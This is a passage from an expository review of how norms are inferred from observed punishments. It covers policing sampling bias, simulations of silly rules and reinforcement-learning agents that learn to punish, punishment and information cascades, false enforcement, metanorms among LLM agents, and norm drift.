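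An agent that knows the probability of being watched can correct for unequal attention by weighting each punishment by one divided by that probability. In the example, group A's 60 punishments become 60/0.6 = 100, and group B's 20 become 20/0.2 = 100, which are the true numbers of violations. Ensign and colleagues achieve the same effect by discarding records. If the officer visits one area 90 per cent of the time, the system ignores 90 per cent of the crimes discovered there and 10 per cent of those in the other area. In simulation, this moved both their urn model and PredPol's algorithm close to the correct shares, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

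Reweighting becomes unreliable when enforcers watch very few of a group's acts, and impossible when they watch none. If they watch only 1 per cent of group B's acts, they see ten acts, and there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them is a violation. The estimate for the group would then be zero, whereas a single observed violation would count as 100.

Reweighting also doesn't correct for false punishments. Suppose people break a rule in only 1 per cent of their acts, and enforcers mistakenly punish 1 per cent of the harmless acts they see. Among 600 watched acts, enforcers will punish about six violations and about six harmless acts, and reweighting multiplies both counts.

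Random checks solve the problem of groups that nobody watches. If enforcers set aside time to check a random 5 per cent of each group's acts, they will see 50 acts per group in each round. An estimate from one round will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, but after 20 rounds the error falls to about 1 point. The drawback is that enforcers spend time where they expect to find little. A newcomer who cannot tell enforcers where to look can still choose at random which occasions to observe.

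Someone must still judge whether each sampled act was a violation, and the judges may be biased. Choosing judges in proportion to the population may not fix this. In Chen and Lee's simulations, when a majority of five moderators decided each case, Black people were less well protected than white people until they made up about 60 per cent of the moderators. Lesbian, gay and bisexual people were less well protected than everyone else until they made up about 70 per cent.

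## Reinforcement learners that learn what to punish

An agent that has learned a norm may start to enforce it, and its punishments then become evidence for other agents. Researchers have simulated groups whose members all learn from one another's punishments. Much of this work began with the puzzle of why groups enforce silly rules, which are norms whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Enforcing them takes effort, and the benefit to the group is not obvious.

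### Silly rules as evidence of enforcement

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) takes an example from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep the finished arrows warm. Ethnographers who lived with them thought many of these steps did not improve the arrows. On nine foraging trips, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine of them.

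A robot that learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning might keep only the steps that help an arrow fly, and so break the group's norms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main evidence that the other steps are norms is that the Awá mock the one man who makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers and much longer shafts. This evidence is suggestive at best, because he is also the only man who does not socialise with the village, and people may mock him for other reasons.

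They explain such rules as a way for members to find out whether the group still enforces any rules at all. Someone who sees bystanders rebuke a stranger for breaking a dress code learns that people here are willing to punish, without first having to suffer a theft.

Each interaction in the simulation involves a victim, a bystander and an outsider, who breaks a rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider complies and loses 1 when the outsider doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim's score stays the same either way. Punishers signal in every interaction that they are willing to punish, which slightly lowers their score. Members know all the rules but not what share of the group are punishers, and they can leave permanently at any time. Ignoring the points lost to signalling, staying is worthwhile only if more than half of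 the members are punishers.

Members estimate that share by counting the punishers (*a*) and non-punishers (*b*) they have met:

estimated share of punishers = a / (a + b).

The counts include imaginary starting values, which represent what a member believed beforehand. A confident member might start with 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, an estimate of 60 per cent, and meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 59 per cent. A member whose confidence has been shaken might start with 1.2 and 0.8, which also gives 60 per cent, but meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate to 40 per cent, and the member may leave a group that is working well.

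Silly rules add interactions without adding risk. If nine interactions in ten fall under silly rules, a member meets ten bystanders for every important interaction. If six of those ten are punishers, the shaken member's estimate is again 60 per cent (7.2/12), but now rests on more evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free, silly rules can remove almost all the loss from not knowing the share of punishers. In the proof, a member stays for 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decides whether to leave, where *d* is the proportion of interactions that fall under silly rules. If *d* is 0.9999, the member stays for 100 interactions, and the expected number of important ones is 0.01. The member therefore learns a great deal about the group at almost no risk.

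When signalling has a cost, the value of silly rules depends on the group's situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings.

| Situation | Real share of punishers | Members' initial estimate | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 60%, confident | More groups shrink and collapse |
| False alarm | 60% | 60%, uncertain | More groups survive, if signalling is cheap |
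| Real decline | 40% | 60%, uncertain | Groups break up sooner, if signalling is cheap |

After a false alarm, about 75 per cent of the groups in which nine in ten interactions were silly lasted 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and those that did had lost most of their members. When the decline is real, breaking up sooner is an advantage, because members could expect to lose by staying.

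Punishers must lose very few points by signalling. In a group with 60 per cent punishers, the victim in an important interaction gains 0.2 points on average. Each member is the victim half of the time, so membership is worth 0.1 points per important interaction. With 19 silly interactions for every important one, a punisher who loses 0.02 points each time loses 0.4 points over the same period, four times what membership is worth. If the loss is 0.0005 points each time, the total is only 0.01.

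These members already know every rule, but a newcomer has to learn the silly rules as well as the important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an artificial newcomer could make two mistakes if it treated all enforced rules alike. It might expect dress codes to be as similar from place to place as rules against speeding. It might also break an important rule to keep a silly one when it could not obey every rule. To avoid these mistakes, it would need to know which rules are silly, and that is often hard to tell from outside.

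They also raise the possibility, which the simulation did not test, that artificial agents could reduce a group's evidence about enforcement by not taking part in its silly rules. For example, if many self-driving cars ignored the petty customs of the road, human drivers would have fewer chances to see whether anyone still enforces the important ones.

### Silly rules as practice

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that silly rules may also benefit a group by giving it practice in punishing. In the title, "spurious" refers to silly rules that the group actually enforces, rather than norms that exist only in an observer's mind.

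The agents are neural networks that start out acting at random and learn by reinforcement. Eight agents at a time move around a small world, eat berries of many colours and can fire a "punishing beam" at one another. Pink berries are poisonous. The poison has no effect for 100 time steps, then reduces the reward the agent gets from other berries. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one caused the harm.

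A taboo can make it easier for agents to learn what to punish. When an agent eats a forbidden berry, the other agents see its colour change. The agent cannot see this mark on itself, and the mark disappears once another agent punishes it. Agents are rewarded for punishing marked agents and penalised for punishing anyone else.

| Event | Agent that acts | Target | Group in total |
|---|---|---|---|
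| Eats a berry | +4 | | +4 |
| Eats a berry while poisoned | +1 | | +1 |
| Punishes a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Punishes an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

An agent that is unsure whether its target has a mark should fire only if the probability is above about 57 per cent, because it gains 15 points for a correct punishment and loses 20 for a mistaken one. An agent tempted by a forbidden berry worth 4 points should leave it alone if the chance of a 35-point punishment is above 4/35, or about 11 per cent, even if the berry is harmless. Enforcement can therefore miss most violations and still make obedience the better choice. But even correct punishments lower the group's total score, so a taboo benefits the group only if it prevents enough poisoning to make up for that loss.

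Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules.

| Rules | Berries that lead to a mark | Avoidance of poison | Total reward of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Agents never learned it | Lowest, once initial learning was over |
| Useful rule | Pink | Agents learned it | Higher |
| Useful rule and silly rule | Pink and one harmless colour | Agents learned it faster and more thoroughly | Highest for part of training |

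The advantage of adding the silly rule was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant difference in total reward in the fourth, fifth and sixth. After they corrected for making ten comparisons, only the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant.

*Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, suggests two reasons why the advantage did not last. The group keeps losing something by enforcing a useless rule, and agents may have avoided poison in clumsy ways, such as moving more slowly. The losses might have been larger in a harsher world. Berries were plentiful and came in 24 colours, so agents lost little by giving up one harmless kind.

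Agents first stopped punishing unmarked agents, which had only lost them points. They then got better at punishing marked ones, and finally began to avoid the forbidden berries. Groups with two forbidden colours had more violations early in training, and so more opportunities to practise punishing. Later in training, they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with one.

Köster and colleagues tested what each agent had learned by putting it in a room that was empty except for a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. This fits the idea that they had practised more.

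The evidence that practice causes the improvement is weaker than the evidence that the silly rule causes it. Among the 15 groups with only the useful rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the next fifth (correlation −0.79). Among the 15 groups that also had the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant. However, these groups all punished a lot, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

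A second useful rule would presumably have provided practice too. But the earlier version of the paper points out that a group must understand what causes harm to invent a useful rule, whereas it can make up a silly one at any time.

### What the marks leave out

Because offenders are marked, agents have to infer much less than an observer of norms normally would. To enforce a taboo, an agent only has to recognise the colour of a marked agent, chase it and fire, without knowing which berry the offender ate or even that the group has a rule about berries. To comply, it has to learn which colours tend to bring punishment. Köster and colleagues fixed the rules in advance, so the experiment shows how agents learn to enforce and obey a norm, but not how a group arrives at one or how an enforcer works out what it is.

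The marks may also make practice at punishing seem more useful than it is. Köster and colleagues argue that skill in punishing carries over from one norm to another, because most of it concerns how to deal with the violator. In their simulation all of it carries over, since every violator looks the same. Less would carry over among people, because someone who is good at spotting litterers still has to learn what a breach of funeral dress looks like.

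The environment also gives agents a large reward for punishing the right targets. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown why such a reward would exist.

### Learning from the group what to punish

Vinitsky and colleagues removed both aids in their Classifier Norm Model. In their environments, an act is a violation only if the group tends to punish similar acts. Each agent has to predict what the others would punish and earns an extra reward for punishing in line with its prediction.

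The predictions come from a classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and gives the probability Ψ that an agent in a position to punish would do so. It learns from a public record of sanctioning opportunities. For each one, the record contains the context *c*, meaning what the potential punisher saw, and the outcome *z*, which is 1 if it fired its beam and 0 if it did not. Holding fire counts as approval. Over *M* opportunities, training reduces the loss

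L = (1/M) Σ [−z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))].

The loss is small when the classifier assigns a high probability to what happened. If it predicts punishment with a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the agent fires and 1.61 when it does not.

The extra reward is called a pseudoreward, because it comes from inside the agent and not from the environment.

| | Classifier predicts punishment (Ψ ≥ 0.5) | Classifier predicts approval (Ψ < 0.5) |
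|---|---|---|
| Agent punishes | +α | −β |
| Agent does not punish | 0 | 0 |

Vinitsky and colleagues usually set the penalty β at twice the reward α. An agent that lets a violation pass misses the reward but incurs no penalty, so these groups have no metanorm against leniency.

A detail of the training makes the classifier very sensitive to small differences. Vinitsky and colleagues gave the punished and unpunished opportunities equal total weight, however rare punishment was. Suppose agents fire in 2 per cent of all opportunities, but in 3 per cent of those where the target is grey. With ordinary weighting, an ideal classifier would give grey targets a probability of 0.03, far below the threshold of 0.5, and agents would never earn the bonus. With equal weighting, the figure becomes

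(0.03/0.02) / (0.03/0.02 + 0.97/0.98) ≈ 0.60,

so agents now earn a bonus for punishing grey targets. In effect, the classifier predicts punishment for anything that agents punish more often than average, even if they nearly always let it pass.

### Berries and pollution

In one of the two environments, 16 agents live among berry patches that they can replant in red, green or blue. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more common that colour is. Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half have the same preference for green. The group does best if everyone plants the same colour, but the two halves prefer different colours, and each agent would rather eat than plant.

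In the other environment, apples grow well only if agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution and leave the other. Cleaning both equally achieves nothing. As with the berries, agents have to settle on the same kind of work, and enough of them have to do it.

Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and those that mostly eat turn grey. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to chocolate on a child's face, which lets a parent blame the child without having seen the theft. One hit from a beam freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes the agent for another 25 steps.

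In both environments, groups with the classifier and pseudoreward earned more than groups of ordinary reinforcement learners, even after subtracting the harm done by punishments. In the berry environment, the most common colour took up more than half of the patches on average. These groups fired about as often as the ordinary learners in the berry environment and more often in the pollution one, so the improvement must have come from whom they punished and when.

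Punishment also gave agents a reason to plant the colour that the group had settled on. Vinitsky and colleagues estimated that agents planting this dominant colour were less likely to be hit than grey agents or those planting the second most common colour.

### How chance becomes a norm

This process does not favour the best colour. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect, in which the group magnifies weak patterns from early on, when agents still act more or less at random. For example, agents might by chance punish blue planters slightly less often than others, and the group would then magnify that difference.

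1. The classifiers detect the difference and predict punishment for agents of other colours.
2. Agents earn the pseudoreward for punishing those agents, so they do it more often.
3. The public record now contains a stronger pattern, which makes the classifiers more confident.
4. Agents learn that planting blue is safer, and more of them do it.

Some groups did settle on blue, which is nobody's favourite. This is still better than no agreement, partly because berries grow three times as fast when every patch has the same colour as when the three colours have equal shares. If agents eat whatever grows, an evenly mixed field that yields 1.33 points in a given time would yield 3 points if it were all blue and 4.5 if it were all red or all green. A group with a blue norm therefore earns much more than one with no norm, but a third less than it would with a red or green one.

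The punishments would be a better guide to the group's tastes than its planting, because they show that agents have a reason to plant blue berries whatever they like to eat. An observer who saw only the planting might conclude that these agents love blue berries.

The effect resembles bias amplification in policing, except that in the berry world the other agents change their behaviour to fit the pattern. The accidental pattern thus becomes a norm that the group actually holds, and a newcomer who arrived at the end and inferred a rule in favour of blue would be correct.

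### Hitting a rival for food

Agents in both environments also have a selfish reason to fire, since a frozen rival cannot eat the nearest berry. The record does not show why an agent fired, and the classifier treats every hit as disapproval.

This confusion probably affects what the classifiers learn. In a test where their predictions had no influence on the agents, the classifiers could still predict hits accurately from a single image, so the firing was predictable even without the pseudoreward. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that agents may have been following simple habits, such as firing at anyone who might compete for a visible berry, or at agents of a particular colour.

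If agents often fire at rivals beside a berry, the classifiers may learn that the group disapproves of standing there. The pseudoreward would then encourage agents to punish this even when they have no use for the berry. The classifiers would be wrong at first, but if every agent made the same mistake and acted on it, the agents would create the norm. To avoid this, an agent would have to consider the punisher's motives, as people do in Radkani and colleagues' inverse planning model. For example, a hit from an agent that immediately takes the berry is poor evidence of disapproval.

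Vinitsky and colleagues compare their sanctions to car horns, which drivers use both to scold and to warn. They think context usually makes the driver's intention obvious to people. Their classifier has much less context, because its input is a single frame. It could not learn a norm such as returning borrowed things unless borrowers who broke the norm looked different from those who followed it.

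### Public and private punishments

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested whether the record has to be public. In ten runs of the pollution environment, they trained each classifier only on the sanctions its own agent had observed. These groups did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as groups with a shared record. Each agent had far fewer examples, so its classifier probably learned the norm less accurately. The classifiers may also have differed on what the group punishes, which would make it harder for the agents to agree on one kind of work.

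The size of the pseudoreward mattered less. With α and β both at 0.9, an agent could gain by firing against its classifier's output if this won it an apple, worth 1 point. Total reward fell slightly but stayed above that of ordinary learners. But the results depended on stopping the classifiers' training partway through. When the classifiers kept learning, groups lost most of their early gains.

Vinitsky and colleagues do not fully explain how their groups choose a norm, and they accept that in some environments the method might produce only harmful or unfair ones. A motive to punish what others punish can support almost any rule, as Boyd and Richerson's model of punishment would suggest.

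### Extensions and alternatives

Several later projects change what agents know about the group's norms. In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi and colleagues give reinforcement learners an "altar", a feature of the environment that encodes which actions the group punishes. They compare agents with and without an altar. Agents with one do not have to infer the norm from a record that mixes punishment for breaking it with fights over food.

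A public statement of the rules is useful only if the group enforces it. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes language model agents that learn which of the available authorities their community follows. An agent predicts whether the community will criticise an act and whether each authority would condemn it, then gives more weight to authorities whose verdicts match the community's. In a test with a single authority that the community ignored, the agent learned to disobey it when there were enough other agents around. A new employee could use the same approach to learn that nobody enforces the sign banning phones.

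Leibo and colleagues object to treating sanctions as fixed penalties. In the berry simulations, a hit from a beam hurts every agent in the same way, and Vinitsky and colleagues' agents know from the start that it counts as disapproval. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, whether a gesture expresses approval or disapproval is itself a convention that people have to learn. The objection matters most for newcomers, like the anthropologist who did not recognise her Inuit hosts' warnings. Leibo and colleagues still consider a classifier trained on sanctions compatible with their view, because an actor who draws on memories of past sanctions is implicitly classifying acts too.

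*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) explains how norms can also emerge through correlated equilibria, in which everyone bases their choice on a common signal and nobody gains by ignoring it. Traffic lights are the standard example. Drivers stop at red partly because they expect the cross traffic to move, so the arrangement can hold even where nobody is watching for offenders.

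It is unclear whether the results on silly rules and bandwagons extend to language model agents. *NormGym* and the study by Wynn and colleagues both use silly rules but keep the community's norm fixed. They therefore don't test whether such rules help a group, or whether language model agents would turn one another's accidental punishments into a norm.

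## How one punishment leads to others

Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents a bonus for punishing whatever the group tended to punish. Seeing others punish can be enough to make people punish more, even without a bonus. When each new punisher punishes because others already have, the result is a punishment cascade, which can start with a mistake.

### Learning to punish from others

In *Learning moral values*, FeldmanHall, Otto and Phelps (2018) studied how people respond when another player divides money unfairly. Participants could punish that player or just compensate themselves, and at first they strongly preferred compensation. They then made the same choice on behalf of someone else, and learned after each decision what that person would have wanted. After acting for just one person who preferred harsh punishment, participants punished more on their own behalf than they had at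 the start.

In *Crowdsourcing punishment*, Son, Bhandari and FeldmanHall (2019) used a version of the same game to measure how a group influences punishment. One player had 10 dollars and offered the participant between 1 and 4 of them. The participant could accept, raise their own payment to match the other player's, or reverse the split. Matching and reversing paid the participant the same amount, so the only reason to reverse was to leave the other player worse off. In the group version, participants saw how four other people had voted before voting themselves. Each additional punisher made them more likely to punish, and the group raised their predicted rate of punishment by up to 30 percentage points. In further experiments, people deciding as jurors were less swayed by the group than victims were.

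Son and colleagues controlled how the four others voted, so they measured only how a person responds to others' votes, without tracking how that response affects others in turn. On average, the response looks too weak to sustain a cascade, in which each new punisher has to bring in at least one more. If everyone responded this strongly, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of punishers would make each person about 3 points more likely to punish. That increase would add another 0.9 points, and the total rise would level off at about 14 points.

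People can also learn to punish others at their own expense. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People rarely reject offers that are unfair in their own favour. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others’ preferences*, 200 participants made decisions for a "teacher". Half had a teacher who rejected most unequal offers, and half had one who mainly rejected offers that left the teacher with less than the proposer. When participants played for themselves again, the rejection rate for offers that gave them 90 cents out of a dollar rose by about 15 percentage points more in the first group than in the second. The first group had in effect learned to punish generosity, but the journal's assessment calls the evidence incomplete because the difference might partly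 reflect fading guilt in the second group, whose teacher was more selfish.

These games involve one kind of offence, whereas a metanorm can apply to many. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn such general rules. They asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to 17 offences, such as swearing in a daycare. The options were to do nothing, gossip about the offender, avoid them or make a derogatory remark. Participants chose to do nothing 73 per cent of the time.

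Participants then guessed how other people had reacted to 22 new offences, and saw the answers. Désilets and colleagues had selected real answers so that 15 of the 22 showed the same punishment, which was gossip for one group, avoidance for another and confrontation for the third. Finally, participants responded to the original 17 offences again. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the estimated probability of each punishment for an offence of average seriousness.

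| Punishment | Group that had mostly seen it | Other two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip | +3.4 | +1.0 and +1.0 |
| Avoidance | +1.4 | +0.1 and +0.3 |
| Confrontation | +0.6 | +0.1 and +0.1 |

Participants had never seen anyone react to the 17 offences, so they must have learned something more general than how to treat a particular act. The effects are small, though. Only the increase in gossip was significantly larger than in both other groups, and the other two increases were each significantly larger than in just one. Every group also saw far more punishment than inaction. With no mostly-inaction group for comparison, the general rise in punishment could have come partly from answering the same questions twice.

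Participants hardly changed their ratings of how inappropriate the offences were. People may therefore punish an act more often without thinking any worse of it. An observer who takes each new punishment as a fresh judgement of the act would overestimate how strongly the group disapproves.

### When two punishments are enough

Following earlier punishers can be reasonable, since they may know something about the rules. But if everyone reasons this way, a large group can end up relying on the evidence of two people. Economists call this an information cascade.

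Suppose someone starts recording a meeting, and the others decide in turn whether to object. Recording is as likely to be forbidden as allowed. Each person has a private clue, such as a half-remembered remark by the manager, that is right two times in three. They can see earlier decisions but not the clues behind them. If the evidence is balanced, they follow their own clue.

The first person acts on their own clue. So does the second, because if their clue conflicts with the first person's decision, the signs are balanced. If both object, the third person has two signs that recording is forbidden and at most one that it is allowed, so they object whatever their own clue suggests. The fourth person therefore learns nothing about the third person's clue from that objection and is in the same position as the third, as is everyone after them.

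If recording is actually allowed, the first two are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise they disagree, the signs balance, and the next two people start afresh. The probability that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

One run in five ends with everyone objecting to something harmless, however many people are in the room. If 101 people instead wrote down their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. Seeing the first 50 people object raises the odds of a rule by a factor of only four, because their objections reflect just two clues, each of which doubles the odds. An outsider might mistake this for overwhelming evidence.

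This calculation assumes that people can see when others decide not to object, but often they can't. Someone reading angry replies to a post, for example, does not see the readers who scrolled past it. Suppose people in the meeting notice objections but overlook silence. Nothing then offsets the objections of people with wrong clues, and once two have objected, everyone else joins in. With ten people, the probability that at least two object to a permitted recording is 90 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. When silence is visible, the probability of a wrong cascade is about 20 per cent.

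Overlooking silence also makes the objections poor evidence. If recording is forbidden, at least two of the ten will object with a probability of over 99.9 per cent. Such a cascade is almost as likely without a rule, so it raises the odds of a rule by a factor of only 1.1. When there is no rule, a newcomer who did not know this would probably infer one. Unlike the bandwagon effect among Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, the cascade does not make the norm real, because the objections do not change whether recording is allowed.

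### Enforcing norms that few believe in

People also enforce norms they privately oppose, unlike people in an information cascade, who think the others know better. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) describes research by Kitts on five vegetarian student cooperatives. Members enforced the dietary rules in public but broke them in private, and they overestimated how much the others supported the rules. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most of a group rejects a norm but each member thinks the others accept it.

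Centola and colleagues modelled how such a norm could spread. A few agents are true believers, who always comply and may pressure neighbours who don't. The rest are disbelievers, who would prefer to break the norm but have weaker convictions. A disbeliever complies if

(neighbours enforcing the norm − neighbours enforcing its opposite) / all neighbours > S,

where S, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the disbeliever's conviction. Under enough pressure, disbelievers may also start to enforce the norm, which adds to the pressure on their own neighbours.

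When every agent could see every other, unpopular norms never took over. An invented example shows why. If ten people in a population of 1,000 enforce a norm, they exert a pressure of about 0.01 on someone who sees the whole population, which will sway hardly anyone. On someone who sees only four neighbours, a single enforcer exerts a pressure of 0.25. That is enough to sway a disbeliever with a conviction of 0.2, who may then help sway another.

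Centola and colleagues were surprised to find that cascades became less likely when there were more true believers or more ties between distant parts of the network. The model's rules suggest possible reasons. True believers enforce the norm only when they are dissatisfied with how others behave, so those who live among other believers have little reason to enforce it. A distant tie may expose someone to only one enforcer when it would take two to sway them, whereas close neighbours are more likely to be pressured together.

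The model doesn't explain why people who dislike a norm would punish others for breaking it. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, argue that they do so to look sincere. True believers may suspect that someone who merely complies is doing it for approval. Criticising a deviant is an easy way to look like a believer. In witch trials, people who had confessed proved their sincerity by naming others.

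Willer and colleagues tested this idea at a wine tasting. According to The Christian Post's *Going Along With Popular Opinion*, participants tasted three samples from the same bottle, one tainted with vinegar, and heard the researchers' accomplices praise the tainted one as the best. Half of the participants gave in to the pressure and agreed, then publicly criticised the one person who had not. Willer and colleagues found the same pattern when participants evaluated an academic text. In a third study, people who enforced a norm appeared to others to genuinely support it.

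Most enforcement fades as people comply, because there is less behaviour left to change. False enforcement can instead grow, because more people then have to prove that their compliance is sincere. It also makes an unpopular norm harder to remove. A norm that rests only on a mistaken belief about what others think may collapse when someone speaks up, but under false enforcement that person is punished. A newcomer can therefore correctly infer from the punishments that the group enforces the norm, but would be wrong to conclude that most members approve of it.

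Enforcers may not always continue to appear sincere. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2019), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point to cases where audiences suspected enforcers of hiding their own violations. If such suspicion is common, an insecure member has less to gain by punishing, and false enforcement should spread less easily than Willer and colleagues' third study suggests.

### Outrage that earns approval

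Online, people can also learn to punish because others reward them for it. *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users whose outrage had received likes and shares were more likely to express outrage again. Users also adjusted their outrage to what was normal in their networks. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, feedback made less difference, perhaps because users could already see what others expected.

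Twitter data alone cannot show that the feedback caused the later outrage, because a shocking news story could increase both. Two experiments with 240 participants in total support the causal explanation. Someone can learn from feedback to express outrage without having seen earlier critics or believing that they knew anything about the offence. But others can see that person's outrage and may treat it as independent evidence that the offence was serious.

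### Feuds and metanorms

A series of punishments can also be a feud, in which people who have been punished strike back. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games*, let players retaliate after a round of punishment, and they did so after about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperative players became less willing to punish those who contributed little, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

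Feuds and cascades would look different in a record of who punished whom. In a cascade, many people punish the same person or the same kind of act, while in a feud, the person punished carries out the next punishment. An observer who ignored this order might take the retaliation as evidence of a norm against whatever the first punisher happened to be doing at the time.

Metanorms can produce a third pattern, in which people punish someone for failing to punish, as in Boyd and Richerson's model. Axelrod had already proposed the idea in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Centola and colleagues give the example of honour codes under which a student who fails to report a cheat is also guilty, as is anyone who fails to report that student. To an outside observer, the group may seem to be punishing people who did nothing. To infer the rule, the observer needs to know that those people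 passed up a chance to sanction someone.

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapts Axelrod's game for agents running on GPT-4. Each agent took a test worth about 50 points and could cheat to gain about 30 more. Everyone then saw who had cheated, and the agents discussed the results in turn. Any agent could give up 20 points to make another lose 90. An agent that expected at most one punishment could therefore raise its expected score by cheating, as long as the chance of being punished was below one in three.

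The prompts gave each agent a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. Agents punished most when both were high, but the ten runs with these settings varied widely. In two of them, nobody punished anyone. In two others, almost everyone cheated, and other agents punished those that punished cheating, judging that punishing cheats when everyone cheats "disrupted order". In two more runs, an honest agent punished a cheat and a second cheat retaliated on the first one's behalf. In their messages, the agents described this as protecting others that used the same strategy.

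Horiguchi and colleagues present these results as the emergence of metanorms, which their abstract defines as norms of punishing those who do not punish cheating. But in the two runs where nearly everyone cheated, the agents punished those who *did* punish cheating. That could still be a metanorm in the broader sense, a shared rule against punishing cheats, although two runs are little evidence that such a rule was stable. The four runs also show that a count of punishments can mislead. An observer who knew that an agent had been punished, but not why, could not tell whether the group objected to cheating or to punishing it.

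Anagnou and Salge object that the experimenters gave the agents a game and a reason to care about points, so the results may largely follow from the payoffs. They note similar limits in a study by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents could spend resources to punish one another in a game about giving. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet used punishment sparingly and scored somewhat higher with it, while agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that they lost resources. All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

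### What stops a cascade

An information cascade is easy to break because it rests on little evidence. In the example of the meeting, the first two objections make the odds of a rule 4 to 1, and later ones add nothing. Suppose a later person has checked the policy, using a kind of check that is right nine times in ten. Their evidence favours "allowed" by 9 to 1, which outweighs the 4 to 1, so they do not object. If the others know how reliable this evidence is, they will put the combined odds at 9 to 4 in favour of "allowed". The next person will then not object even if their own clue suggests that recording is forbidden, so one well-informed person has reversed the cascade.

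People can also decide before they see what others do. In one of Son and colleagues' experiments, participants voted first and knew only how earlier groups had voted in similar cases. The estimated effect of other punishers was about a quarter as large as when participants voted last (0.28 compared with 1.06). This is fairly direct evidence that the order of decisions matters, although the two figures come from separate experiments. The remaining effect suggests that people apply what they have learned about punishment in one group to the next.

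Recording who saw an act but did not punish it would correct the bias that arises when only punishments are visible. For example, a moderator could show how many people had read a post as well as how many had reported it. This correction follows from the calculation above, but the experiments described here did not test it. It would work less well if people stayed silent out of fear, because their silence would not reflect what they thought.

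Where fear is the problem, privacy may help more. Centola and colleagues cite Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer but stopped when they could answer anonymously. Language models showed a similar effect in a 2026 study by Bito and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge describe. The models voted in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer, and they followed their peers more when the ballot was named than when it was secret. Both findings concern opinions rather than punishments, and a secret ballot can't stop someone from criticising a deviant in public.

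Pluralistic ignorance should weaken when people learn what others privately think. In *Living a Lie*, Duffy and Lafky (2018) studied groups in which a minority opinion gradually became the majority one, and they point out that people who held this opinion didn't know that others shared it. A private poll with published results would address this directly. It may do less to reduce false enforcement, since someone who has criticised deviants in public has a reputation for sincerity to protect.

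The threat of retaliation also discourages punishers, but it deters those who are right as well as those who are mistaken. In Nikiforakis's experiment, it deterred people from punishing free riders, and cooperation collapsed. Growing penalties for false reports are more selective, and they worked well in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments. But in a group with unwritten norms, whoever checks the reports may have learned the norms from the same cascade and so may share the punishers' mistake.

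## How inferred norms drift over time

Each newcomer to a group has to infer its norms from whatever is visible at the time. Errors or gaps in this learning can lead newcomers to infer something slightly different from what the group held before. If this keeps happening as newcomers replace old members, the norm gradually changes, even if nobody wants it to. This is called norm drift.

### How obedience removes the evidence

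Successful enforcement creates one such gap. Suppose a rule applies to 100 acts a day, people break it 20 per cent of the time, and members punish half the violations. A newcomer then sees ten punishments a day. Once violations fall to 1 per cent, the newcomer sees one punishment every two days.

The remaining punishments are also harder to interpret. If members mistakenly punish 1 per cent of harmless acts, about 93 per cent of punishments are for real violations at first. That share falls to about a third once violations become rare.

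Compliance is also evidence, but it is ambiguous. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a population of language model agents may all contribute generously because they imitate one another, because they share expectations, or because generosity earns them favourable treatment. The behaviour looks the same in each case but may not be equally stable. A newcomer who mistakes a norm for a habit will have no reason to enforce it.

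The loss of evidence can correct itself for a while. Newcomers who don't know the rule will break it, older members will punish them, and the evidence will reappear. This stops once the members who remember the rule have left or lost the habit of punishing.

### A classifier that kept learning

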